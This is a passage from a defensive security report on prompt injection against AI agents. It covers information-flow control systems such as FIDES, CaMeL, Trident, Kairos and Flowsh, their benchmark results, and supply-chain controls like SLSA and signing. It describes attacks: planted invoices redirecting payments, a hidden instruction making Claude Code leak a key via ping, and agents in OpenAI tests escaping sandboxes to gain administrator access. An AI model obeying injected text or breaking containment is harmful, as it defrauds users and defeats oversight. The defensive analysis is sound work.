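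Suppose 20 of the 20,000 passages in a collection are hostile, again 0.1%, and the attacker wrote all 20 to match questions about suppliers' bank details. Of 1,000 tasks, the ten about bank details all retrieve hostile text and the other 990 retrieve none. The attacker has reached every task in which a false account number could redirect a payment, yet the company looks safer because the overall rate is 1%, half the earlier estimate.

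The experiment by Zou and colleagues shows how far off the random estimate can be. The gap between the attack's success rate and chance was largest on Natural Questions. Random draws would have retrieved a planted text for about 1 question in 107,000, but the attack succeeded on 97% of questions.

A threat modeller should therefore make a separate estimate for each kind of task. For tasks that lead to a consequential action, it is sensible to assume that an attacker who can write to the source will target them and that the hostile text will be among the results. Whether the later steps in the path hold remains uncertain. The 0.1% is also a guess.

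### What recorded incidents can tell us

OWASP has started to use real incidents in setting its priorities. Invicti reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases for the 2026 list, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says security teams fight it hard, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but it conveniently lets a low count support a high ranking. The count may also be low because attackers haven't tried very often yet, or because companies don't report it when somebody fools their assistant. Vulnerability databases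 mostly record flaws in products, so they may not include attacks that arrive in a pasted ticket.

Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top of the incident record, the widest gap on the list. This is a good reason to ask what happens if a source is untrue, as well as whether it contains instructions. Excessive agency, or giving a model more power than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. He concluded that companies should limit what a fooled agent can reach, which supports breaking paths close to the action.

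None of this measures whether threat modelling works. A vulnerability database doesn't record whether the affected company had traced its paths, so the incidents cannot show whether companies that trace their paths find more flaws or suffer fewer attacks. A proper test would be to give the same system, with known flaws, to teams with and without the procedure and compare what they find.

The furniture maker can run a smaller check on its own diagram. It could submit a harmless ticket containing a unique phrase and a request to copy hinge quotes to a test address it owns. Over the next month, it could search the wiki, the memory and the outgoing mail for that phrase. If the phrase turns up somewhere no arrow leads, the diagram is missing a path.

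## Enforcing trust labels during use

A trust label on the furniture maker's mailbox has no effect unless software connects what the purchasing assistant reads to what it does next. Without that connection, the assistant could read a message labelled Anyone and then change a supplier's bank details. *Information-flow control*, a technique much older than AI agents, makes the connection by labelling every input, carrying the labels over to whatever the system derives from those inputs, and checking them before the system acts.

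### From an input to a tool call

Suppose a buyer asks the assistant to check for news of a timber delivery and then schedule the payment. This example needs only two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U).

| What the assistant reads | Label of the item | Label of the session afterwards | Can it schedule the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's request | T | T | Yes |
| The locked page of payment rules | T | T | Yes |
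| An email about the delivery | U | U | No |
| The approved purchase order | T | U | No |

FIDES, a Microsoft system described by Costa and colleagues, attaches labels to each tool result in a separate data field as the tool returns it. The program that runs the agent also keeps a label for the whole conversation, the join of the labels of everything in it. Whatever the model writes next gets that label, because nobody can yet tell reliably which inputs influenced it. When the model requests a tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the policy for that tool, then runs the call, blocks it or asks a person.

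The main rule is the *integrity policy*. As Kim and colleagues state it, an action may run only if the model's decision to take it rests exclusively on inputs from trusted sources. If the request has the label ℓ and its arguments, such as the recipient and the amount, have the labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the strictest version requires

ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T.

A *confidentiality policy* lets data leave only if every recipient has permission to read it. Kim and colleagues allow data out if either policy holds, so an untrusted session can still email a price list to staff who may see it. If the planted note had kept its label, the assistant's attempt to copy suppliers' prices to a stranger would have failed both policies. Persuasive wording in an email can change what the model requests but not how the code checks the request, because the code doesn't process the email's text.

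### Label creep

In the buyer's session, the assistant could not schedule the payment even though the email was harmless and the purchase order was genuine. This is *label creep*, in which one untrusted item can keep the assistant from doing much useful work for the rest of the session. Biba saw the same drawback in the low-water mark policy.

The spread of untrusted labels is a bigger problem for agents than for ordinary programs. *Trident* (2026) explains that in a program, an untrusted value may decide which branch to take, but its influence ends when the branch closes. An agent decides again after every observation, with everything it has read still in its context, so the influence never ends. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an email function that checks labels is useless to an ordinary tool-calling agent because the check would always fail.

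Costa and colleagues measured how label checks affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Without attacks, a basic agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, but 37.5% with label checks switched on. On the Slack tasks, its completion rate fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

The usual remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the context in which the model makes decisions. In April 2023, Willison described a way to do this called the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's output goes into numbered variables, which the privileged model can refer to without seeing their contents.

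CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, adds labels to this design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the quarantined model to extract values from documents, and tags each value with its origin. It checks those tags against a policy before every tool call. An injection that reaches the quarantined model can change a value but cannot add a step to the program.

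The tags matter as much as the separation. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a dual-model agent without tags, in which an injected email makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply. The agent then sends the reply as planned. Tags and a check prevent the notes from being sent, and a computer-checked proof shows that this holds however the quarantined model behaves. Even then, an attacker who could see the full text of refused requests would learn something about the notes.

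FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its planner chooses one step at a time. It hides only the items that would lower the session's label. In the buyer's session, it would store the delivery email in a variable, so the session would stay trusted and the payment could go ahead.

If the buyer wanted to send a colleague a summary of the email, the planner would have the quarantined model write the summary into a second variable and would then pass that variable to the email tool. The buyer's request alone determines the recipient and the decision to send, so the policy can allow an untrusted message body. The planner can also read a variable's contents, but this permanently lowers the session's label.

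Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with hostile instructions planted in the data. Excluding cases the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent. No attacks succeeded against FIDES with label checks on, but 21 did with them off, because the planner could open a variable and continue its task.

This table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

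| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers only some of the lost work. It did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks because GPT-4o had trouble using the variables, while the basic agent lost nothing to the checks, since many travel tools could run in untrusted sessions. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

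The result of zero successful attacks needs careful interpretation because Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. That is a fair way to test enforcement, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

### Planning to need fewer approvals

When a label check blocks an action, the system can ask a person instead of failing the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier comparisons were unfair to label checking because they didn't allow for this. The agents with label checking had to work without any help, while the undefended agents would, in practice, ask for approval before every consequential action.

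The agent Prudentia is built on FIDES, but its planner is given the labels and the policy for each tool. The planner has to justify opening a variable and list the actions it plans to take afterwards. It can also prompt the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows. For example, the user can endorse an email containing ten to-do items once instead of approving each addition to the list.

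On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asks before every consequential action. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia needed fewer approvals across the benchmark than FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8). It also completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). No attack could succeed in these tests, partly because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would reject every hostile action.

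On WASP, a benchmark of browser agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, attacks diverted the undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. But the only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which requires the agent to act on what a stranger wrote.

Endorsing a whole document is convenient, but it makes each decision riskier. If the user overlooks a hostile eleventh item in that email, the system gives it the same authority as the other ten.

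### Choosing the source of each field

Often an action needs only one or two facts from an untrusted document. Trident, published in November 2026, has rules for individual fields. In its main example, a manager forwards a caterer's email with an invoice, and an employee asks the agent to follow the email's instructions and pay. The email contains a hostile notice that the caterer's bank details have changed.

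Trident uses three models. One plans without reading untrusted text, and another reads that text but has no tools. The third writes the rules for the task from the employee's request and the company's policy, before any model opens the email. For this task, the rules allow one payment.

| Part of the payment | Permitted source | What a hostile email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Account number | The vendor's record on file | Nothing, because a number from the email fails the check |
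| Vendor | The email, but only as a choice among three vendors on file | Pick the wrong one of the three |
| Amount | The email, up to $5,000 | Inflate the bill up to the cap |

The same rule would stop the fraudulent timber invoice, unless the purchasing assistant had already copied the false account number into the vendor record. To account for this, Trident treats anything written by an earlier agent task as untrusted when a new task begins.

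It also limits how much the email can steer the plan. Whether the email contains an invoice is a yes-or-no answer, worth 1 bit, and the choice of vendor is worth log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Between them, the two answers have 2 × 3 = 6 possible combinations. In general, if β is the budget for such answers and σ the budget for signals that a step succeeded or failed, both in bits, an attacker can choose among at most

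2^(β + σ)

different sequences of visible actions. This is a proved limit, but a loose one. The median run in the tests used 19 to 26 bits of the first kind and 5 to 10 of the second, depending on the model. Even 24 bits allow about 16.8 million sequences. The budgets never came into play in the main tests, and *Trident* credits the results to hidden text, the rules and human review.

Those tests used a new benchmark, ReplanInject, in which part of the plan for nearly every task comes from an untrusted document. These are the results with GPT-4.1.

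| System | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded if the user approved everything | Approval requests per attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | None |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | None |
| FIDES, no approvals | 5.1% | 0.1% | None |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 1.19 |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0.91 |

If the user instead rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack succeeded against Trident or FIDES with approvals. CaMeL did badly because it writes its program before it reads the instructions in the document. In 574 of its 1,215 runs, it denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker.

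With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Trident completed fewer attacked runs than FIDES with approvals (64.4% against 75.2%), though FIDES asked for approval more often. The tests excluded the newest models because they already resist the attacks in these benchmarks. A company using one of those models would therefore probably gain less security from Trident but still pay for the extra model calls. Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run on ReplanInject, compared with at most about $0.05 for an undefended agent.

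### Controls outside the planner

A company that buys a closed commercial agent can't replace its planner. Kairos, which Hempel and colleagues published in October 2026, runs the unmodified agent in a virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves the machine.

Kairos can release an action, refuse it or hold it for a later decision. Suppose an online guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the project. Many honest guides do the same. Kairos applies the change to a temporary copy and lets the agent continue. When the agent next saves a version, the script tries to send out a private key. The policy refuses that request, and a second model, the reviewer, now has the evidence to discard the script. Kairos can't postpone every decision this way, because an agent that needs a web page can't continue until it receives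 the page.

Kairos also avoids label creep because it checks where a value came from rather than everything the agent has read. For example, it treats a recipient's address as trusted only if that address appears in a trusted source. This matching fails if the agent deliberately disguises a value, so Hempel and colleagues guarantee only that the monitor checks every action, not that it always decides correctly.

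On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without an attack, it completed 85.1% of tasks, about as many as the undefended agent. When Hempel and colleagues made it refuse everything it would otherwise have held, completion dropped to 42.7% and security didn't measurably improve. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, an attacker that kept rewriting its text to get past Kairos succeeded 8.8% of the time. These benchmarks simulate their tools, so the researchers connected Kairos through an adapter and did not test its security on real files and requests.

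Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, extends labels to the command line. A tool that sends email has a predictable effect, but a short command can start programs that read hundreds of files and contact several servers. Flowsh watches what the command actually reads and combines the labels:

command's label = session ⊔ arguments ⊔ files read ⊔ servers contacted.

The system keeps file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes and the changes pass the check. It has to check network requests before sending them because they can't be undone. The labels stay with saved files, so a hostile file stays untrusted when the agent opens it in a new session. For files, this closes the gap that let a saved note carry content from a hostile ticket into the next session.

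Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol under the worst-case assumption that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after it read the hostile text. They compared Flowsh with a sandbox that allows all operations but asks for approval whenever it can't guarantee that one is safe.

| Measure | Permissive sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed | 96.1% | 88.2% |
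| Approvals per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Command-line tasks completed | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approvals per completed command-line task | 9.7 | 0.4 |

In 39 of the 45 attacks that reached the model, Flowsh's first approval request was for the attack itself. A reviewer who hasn't just clicked through six harmless requests may well pay more attention to it, but the study used a perfect simulated reviewer, so it couldn't test this.

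With nobody to approve anything, Flowsh still blocked all 40 attacks but completed only 58.8% of the office tasks. It did worst on tasks that combined untrusted and confidential material, completing 6 of 27 runs. Most of the purchasing assistant's work is of this kind, because the assistant handles strangers' emails alongside suppliers' prices.

### Attacks that pass every check

None of these systems checks whether a statement is true, so a supplier's false delivery date would still get through. Trident's cap would limit the damage from an inflated invoice, but an amount just under the cap would pass. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) showed that false information can also make an agent take a harmful branch of a plan fixed in advance, without any injected instruction.

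Enforcement also depends on the initial labels. Kolluri and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so a courier that changed its descriptions after IT had read them could give the assistant instructions that were labelled as trusted. Kim and colleagues labelled software package registries as trusted in their tests. This is convenient for developers, but the Paperclip attacker's credential-stealing packages were on such a registry, PyPI. If a user asked for one of these packages by name, the code would arrive with the label T, which would give Flowsh no grounds to block it.

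The hardest cases are tasks whose purpose is to follow somebody else's instructions. *Trident* concludes that if a user tells an agent to do what Jane's email says, no policy can always distinguish what the user wanted from what an attacker added. On its three tasks of this kind, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything. The attacks that still got past Kairos in the rewriting test also involved tasks that gave a document authority. For such tasks, the user has to read the instructions first or say which of them the agent may carry out.

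### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities and security firms, gives the general argument for this kind of enforcement. An operating system gives a program limited permissions and checks each request instead of relying on the program to behave. The paper argues that the software around an AI agent should treat the model the same way, without relying on it to resist manipulation.

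The paper points out that researchers have spent years training image classifiers and then language models to resist hostile inputs, and persistent attackers have kept finding ways through. It also argues that instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that decides what the user authorised will sometimes be wrong. A written policy can be wrong too, but people can inspect it, and narrowing it never permits anything it previously prohibited.

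The paper examines eleven attacks on real products and finds a failure to control the flow of information in all of them. In one, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but ran `ping` without asking. Hidden instructions in a code file could make it ping an address that contained a secret key, and looking up that address sent the key to the attacker. The eleven cases are good evidence that the principles describe how agents fail, but weaker evidence that applying them would have prevented the attacks, because the researchers already knew how each attack had happened.

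One objection is that a capable enough model will break out of whatever contains it. During internal tests at OpenAI with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents used a shared package service to communicate between separate sandboxes and reach the internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper attributes this to incomplete containment, because the package service could make requests that nobody checked. That diagnosis is fair, but a defender could say something similar after almost any breach. To support the argument, systems would have to hold up when capable agents try to get out, and benchmarks of planted emails don't test that.

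According to the paper, nobody knows how to track a label precisely through a language model, so systems have to assume that every input influenced every output. One proposed solution is to remove an input, run the model again and see whether its action changes. It is also unclear how finely to label text once it has become a single stream of tokens.

Writing the policies may be the largest difficulty. An agent's permitted actions depend on a request in ordinary language and may change as the work proceeds. Current systems often have a language model translate such requests into formal rules, with no guarantee that the translation is right. Trident's hand-written company policy limits the harm from a bad translation, but someone still had to know that account numbers belong in the vendor record. At the furniture maker, that person probably works in finance and has never written a security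 policy.

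## Which controls for software dependencies work for content

Checks on tool calls limit the damage once hostile text has reached an assistant. The usual controls for software dependencies mostly act earlier, when a component arrives, or later, when someone discovers it was bad. Engineers designed them for files that stay the same after publication, but only some content does. The table compares a dataset that a developer downloads once, a skill that a user installs, and a web page that an agent opens during a task.

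| Control | Fixed dataset | Installed skill | Live web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning and hashes | Reveal later changes | Reveal changes to its files, but not to pages it links to | Work only on a saved copy |
| Signatures | Identify the publisher, but not who wrote each text | Identify whoever holds the author's key | Identify the site at most |
| Provenance | Useful, though often incomplete | Useful if the user knows which origin to expect | Rarely exists |
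| Quarantine | Practical | Practical, but has to restart with each update | Too slow for most pages |
| Supplier checks | Practical for the publisher | Hard when authors use pseudonyms | Practical for a short list of sites |
| Vulnerability notices | Possible, since copies are identical | Possible, since skills have names and versions | No close equivalent |
| Recall | Removes copies, but not their effect on trained models | Depends on finding every installed copy | The owner can delete the page, but agents' notes remain |
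| Rebuilding | Retraining, often very expensive | Reinstalling a clean version and undoing the skill's changes | Rebuilding the index and memory, usually cheap |

### Pinning and hashes

Pinning is the easiest control to apply to content. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* (version 1.0) advises developers to pin components by hash rather than by version number. Whoever controls the registry may be able to replace the file that a version number refers to. The same advice suits datasets and skills, provided that the software compares the hashes, which the agents affected by Plugin4Shell did not do.

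A matching hash is little evidence of quality, however. In guidance published with agencies from seven other countries in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source, so they miss anything that happened before publication. Carlini and colleagues described how an attacker could edit a Wikipedia article minutes before the snapshot program copies it. The hash would still match for every developer who downloaded that snapshot, because the file hasn't changed since it was published.

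A live page has no fixed version to pin, so a company would have to pin a saved copy, as a skill's author can do with linked documentation. That would work for a dozen pages the assistant uses repeatedly, as long as somebody updates the copies. It wouldn't work for web search, which is useful because it finds pages that nobody chose beforehand.

### What SLSA checks

According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, Google based Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) on internal rules that stop any employee from changing production code alone, published it in 2021, and then donated it to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Version 1.2 has a build track, which covers how a package was built from its source code, and adds a source track, which covers how people changed that source.

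| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record shows how somebody built the package | The project uses version control |
| 2 | A hosted build platform signs the record | The platform preserves the history and records who made each change |
| 3 | The platform resists tampering during the build | The platform enforces the organisation's own rules |
| 4 | None yet | Two trusted people review every change |

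The signed records are *attestations*, authenticated statements about a particular file. Whoever receives a package checks its attestations against what they expect, such as a particular repository and build platform.

SLSA defines an artifact as an "immutable blob of data" and accepts any kind, so a dataset, a skill or a saved copy of a web page qualifies. A web address doesn't, because the text behind it can change.

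The framework sorts threats into nine groups, lettered A to I. They can be matched to content roughly as follows.

| SLSA threat | A similar case in content | What SLSA offers |
|---|---|---|
| A: malicious producer | A skill's author writes in an instruction to steal passwords | Nothing direct |
| B: change that evades review | An employee rewrites the purchasing rules without approval | Two-person review |
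| C: subverted source platform | An administrator of the wiki's host alters a page | Protection only if the host has controls on its own administrators |
| D: build from the wrong source | Somebody packages a skill from an unofficial copy of the project | Provenance that names the actual source |
| E: tampering during the build | An intruder alters a dataset while a program is cleaning it | A hardened platform |
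| F: publication of a different file | A thief uploads an altered dataset with a stolen password | Provenance that fails to match the file |
| G: tampering in distribution | A download site serves an altered copy of a dataset | The same comparison, made by the downloader |
| H: selection of the wrong package | A user installs a look-alike skill | Nothing direct for look-alike names |
| I: unsafe use | An assistant obeys an instruction in an invoice | Nothing |

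SLSA is strongest against threats B to G, but many of the content attacks in earlier sections fall under A, H or I. AIR wrote its test skill itself (A), the Paperclip attacker relied on look-alike copies (H), and the fraudster only needed an assistant to act on the invoice (I).

SLSA checks whether somebody produced an item in the expected way. It doesn't judge whether the producer is honest or the text is harmful. Two colleagues could write a hostile skill, approve each other's changes and package it on a hardened platform, and the result could reach the top level of both tracks. SLSA calls the decision to trust a producer "a judgement call with no straightforward answer", and it doesn't address reviewers who approve changes without reading them or who fall for an attacker's tricks. Tricking a reviewer may be easier with prose than with code, since AIR's hostile skill contained only advice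 that an honest author might have given.

SLSA also traces an item back only to the first version that a person wrote or reviewed. This is a sensible place to stop for code, but text is often copied. For the wiki page on hinge faults, even flawless source provenance would identify the helpdesk employee but not the customer who wrote the hostile sentence. To be useful for content, a provenance record needs a field for where the text was copied from.

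SLSA describes a project that requires two-person review for all changes except documentation, which the project defines as files ending in .md. An attacker avoids the review by disguising a malicious program as help.md. SLSA's solution is to remove the exception. If a company keeps such an exception, changes to its agents' skills also go unreviewed. An attacker doesn't need a disguise to exploit this, because SKILL.md is meant to contain prose and the agent acts on it.

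SLSA covers *dependency confusion*, in which an attacker registers the name of a company's internal package on a public registry and waits for a misconfigured computer to fetch it. The company knows where its own packages come from, so a provenance check can reject the attacker's package. A person searching a registry for Paperclip skills doesn't know where they should come from and so has nothing to check their provenance against. SLSA says it does not currently address look-alike names.

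SLSA's model also excludes runtime dependencies, which a program loads only when it runs, and treats each one as a separate artifact with its own threats. This works for an ordinary program with a few dozen of them. But each page the purchasing assistant reads is a runtime dependency, so every search adds more, and hardly any of those pages has an attestation.

### Signing models, datasets and media

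Several projects extend signing and provenance to AI. In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that Google was beginning to sign the provenance of its models. The signed record identifies the account that trained the model, so if an insider overwrites the weights, they no longer match the record.

For models that outsiders download, they recommended Sigstore, a free signing service with keys that expire shortly after use. Hugging Face already let developers sign uploads with long-lived keys, but few did, probably because managing them was a nuisance. Google's library signs a finished model or the intermediate versions saved during training, and OpenSSF has since taken on model signing as a project. Such a signature shows that the user has the version the publisher meant to release, not that the training data was clean.

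Signing was less advanced for data. At the time, Google only planned to offer signatures for datasets, and its provenance records did not show whether anyone had tampered with the data. Chaudhuri and colleagues thought that signatures suited stable datasets with version numbers, but that records a system writes continuously might need "a more specialized approach". The furniture maker's mailbox and memory are both written continuously. Eighteen months later, *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025) still described version control as less mature for datasets than for code.

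*Content credentials* apply a similar idea to media: they are signed records attached to a picture, video or document that state where it came from and how it was edited. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites them as one way to track changes since an item was created, which a plain hash cannot do. A dataset maker could use them to favor pictures from a known news agency. But a missing credential proves little, because most genuine files have none, and a file with a valid credential can still have a false caption.

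*AEX* (2026) proposes signed records for hosted models, which customers reach over the internet. Each record ties a request to the model's complete output, including any changes made by trusted intermediaries. A company that buys access through a reseller could use these records to check whether the reseller altered anything. *AEX* reports a prototype tested on simulated services. If the company's request contained a hostile email, the record would show only that the email arrived intact.

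### Quarantine

The eight-nation guidance advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems, scan it for malicious content and poisoning, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. This is practical for a developer who downloads a dataset once, because the delay matters little, though the scans will miss some backdoors.

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose automating the decision with a gate that examines each model, dataset or package before it enters a trusted environment. The gate checks signed claims about training, such as the data versions and code used, and about release, such as the file format, scan results and permissions the item needs. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the item and records why. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code on loading. The gate holds it and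 lists what is missing. If the team then loads the model in a sandbox and the model tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block the model.

The four-page paper contains a plan for testing the gate but no test results. One planned measure is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one policy. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so the planned count of false alarms on clean items will matter just as much. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor, and they don't claim to stop attackers who adapt.

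Their rule of quarantining anything without enough evidence would be hard to apply on the open web, where few pages have signed claims. The purchasing assistant handles 200 requests a day and reads ten items for each, or 2,000 items daily. If the gate held 1% of them for a person to check, and each check took five minutes, the checks would take an hour and 40 minutes a day while buyers waited for answers. Live pages need a different kind of quarantine, in which a model without tools reads the page immediately and passes on only limited values, as in FIDES.

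Some teams wait before installing new versions, hoping someone else will find any problem first. Discovery took under two hours for the Paperclip attacker's Python packages, 22 days for the hostile skills, and 24 days for flatmap-stream, which then stayed on the registry for almost another month. A company with a 30-day waiting period would have avoided the skills and the Python packages but could still have installed flatmap-stream on November 4, 2018.

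Three cases are too few to base a waiting period on, and waiting delays security fixes. Waiting is especially awkward for AI tools. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that one agent project averaged a release every eight hours, so a company that waits 30 days would be about 90 releases behind. Waiting also doesn't protect against a skill like AIR's, whose files never changed.

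### Supplier checks and the focus on training data

A company that buys a dataset can ask who owns the supplier, how it collects data and who has access. The eight-nation guidance recommends such checks, along with contracts that require suppliers to report incidents. It also recommends keeping an AIBOM, modelling threats and preparing an incident plan for the AI supply chain.

Its advice on data is mostly about training, though. Its question on data poisoning is how an organisation ensures that nobody has tampered with its *training* data. It covers indirect prompt injection in two sentences under the same heading, and later suggests monitoring inputs and outputs to detect it. For risks specific to language models and agents, it refers readers to other sources, such as OWASP's list. The furniture maker doesn't train a model, so it could follow all of the data advice and never look at its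 shared mailbox. The general instruction to model threats is the part most likely to lead it to the mailbox.

The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) compares AI data risks with existing security practice and finds that many are ordinary data risks that access controls, monitoring and encryption already cover. It identifies at least two exceptions: hidden backdoors in neural networks, which need new protections, and poisoned training data, which requires filtering that existing measures don't cover well. Encryption, for example, protects a poisoned document from tampering just as well as a clean one.

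This is a policy analysis rather than an experiment, and its finding about access controls fits public data better than private collections. Nobody can restrict who publishes on the web, but if the furniture maker restricts who can edit its page of purchasing rules, most of the people who could have poisoned that page no longer can. The council's list of seven data components includes training data, model weights and the interfaces that carry data in and out, but has no separate entry for documents that a model reads during use.

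The council also recommends a "know your supplier" approach, based partly on how banks check their customers. It involves looking into a supplier's ownership, its intentions and how easily somebody could pressure it, as well as its security. Checking the courier that runs the tool server this way would take about an afternoon. For a dataset, the check covers the company that assembled it but not the thousands of people whose pages the company copied. For web search, the furniture maker can check the search service, but it can't check a blogger it hasn't encountered yet.

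### Why a web page has no vulnerability number

A disclosed flaw in a widely used program usually gets a number in a public system called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A notice then names the product, the affected versions and any version that fixes the flaw. Companies can look the product up in their software bills of materials (SBOMs) because thousands of users run the same file under the same name.

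AI software fits well into the system of CVEs and security advisories. TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 CVEs directly affecting AI systems in 2025, 34.6% more than the year before. Help Net Security lists 57 security advisories for n8n, a workflow automation tool, and 22 for Claude Code.

Listing hostile text in a vulnerability database would achieve little. EchoLeak has an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, but the entry is for the flaw in Microsoft's assistant, which Microsoft could repair. The email that exploited the flaw has no entry. An attacker can reword the next email in seconds, and a web server can show one text to people and another to agents. There is also no corrected version to install unless the owner of a page publishes one.

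With content, harm also depends more on the reader than it does with most software flaws. The ticket about hinge quotes endangers an assistant that can send email and keep notes, but not one that can only summarise. A notice would have to describe which kinds of agent were at risk, and the people best placed to write it might not know.

Blocklists of web addresses and file hashes are the closest substitute. They suit skills and datasets, which have stable names and many identical copies, so a registry could reasonably number hostile skills and list the affected versions. For a web page, a useful notice would give the address, the dates when the text was hostile, a few characteristic phrases and the actions the text tried to cause. The furniture maker could then search its log for a match. But many hostile messages will reach only one company, so nobody else could issue a notice about them.

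Lists of incidents are a poor way to measure this gap. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) published a round-up of AI incidents and exploits from January 1 to April 11, 2026, which it says isn't meant to be exhaustive. One of its main cases is a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 gigabytes of data, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT as tools to automate parts of the job, so the lack of a CVE for either model wouldn't be evidence about hostile content. If only one of eight incidents on a list like this had an identifier, the low share would partly reflect which incidents the editors chose.

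*OWASP Gen AI Incident & Exploit Round-up, Q2’25* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025) includes a CVE identifier in its heading for a flaw in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM software, but not in its headings for a tool-poisoning attack on GPT-4.1 and a prompt injection in ChatGPT. This is consistent with the CVE system working for flaws in code and struggling with attacks through text, though three headings are too few to prove it.

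### Recall and rebuilding

Recalling a bad software package is hard. SLSA warns that when a project removes a version from its history, it is "almost impossible" to estimate the effects on everyone who built on it, and that copies may survive in backups and on developers' machines. Skills have the same problem, and people with the hostile Paperclip files had to delete them by hand.

Recall of a dataset depends on how detailed its records are. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe two extremes, recording only the dataset's address and cryptographically recording every example in it. The second takes more space and effort, but it would let the developer check whether a particular poisoned page was in the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that the data a training run used may differ from the data the developer was allowed to use. Provenance can establish what was allowed, and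 the paper proposes cryptographic proofs of what was used. With both, a developer could tell which fine-tuned models needed attention.

The next step in software is to rebuild without the bad component. The eight-nation guidance recommends *reproducible builds* for models, in which the developer releases the components and instructions so that users can produce the same model and compare checksums. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider exact repetition much harder for models than for ordinary software, because training often involves improvised steps and specialised hardware. Reproducible builds also do not address threats in the source material, according to SLSA. Two teams that train on the same poisoned documents could get models with matching checksums and the same backdoor.

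Content a system reads during use is often easier to deal with. If the furniture maker finds a hostile passage on its wiki, somebody can delete it that afternoon, and the search index will drop it when it rebuilds overnight. Cleaning the assistant's memory takes longer, because the company has to trace the notes the passage influenced, directly or through other notes. The company then has to review the vendor records the assistant changed and the emails it sent in the meantime.

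Alternatively, the company could restore the assistant's memory from a backup made before the first affected session. This is quicker and less likely to miss something, but it also discards good notes. If the passage had been there for two weeks, the assistant would lose what it had learned from about 2,800 requests. That loss may well be acceptable for an assistant that can schedule payments. Restoring a backup cannot recall an email already sent with suppliers' prices in it.

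### Does the comparison promise too much?

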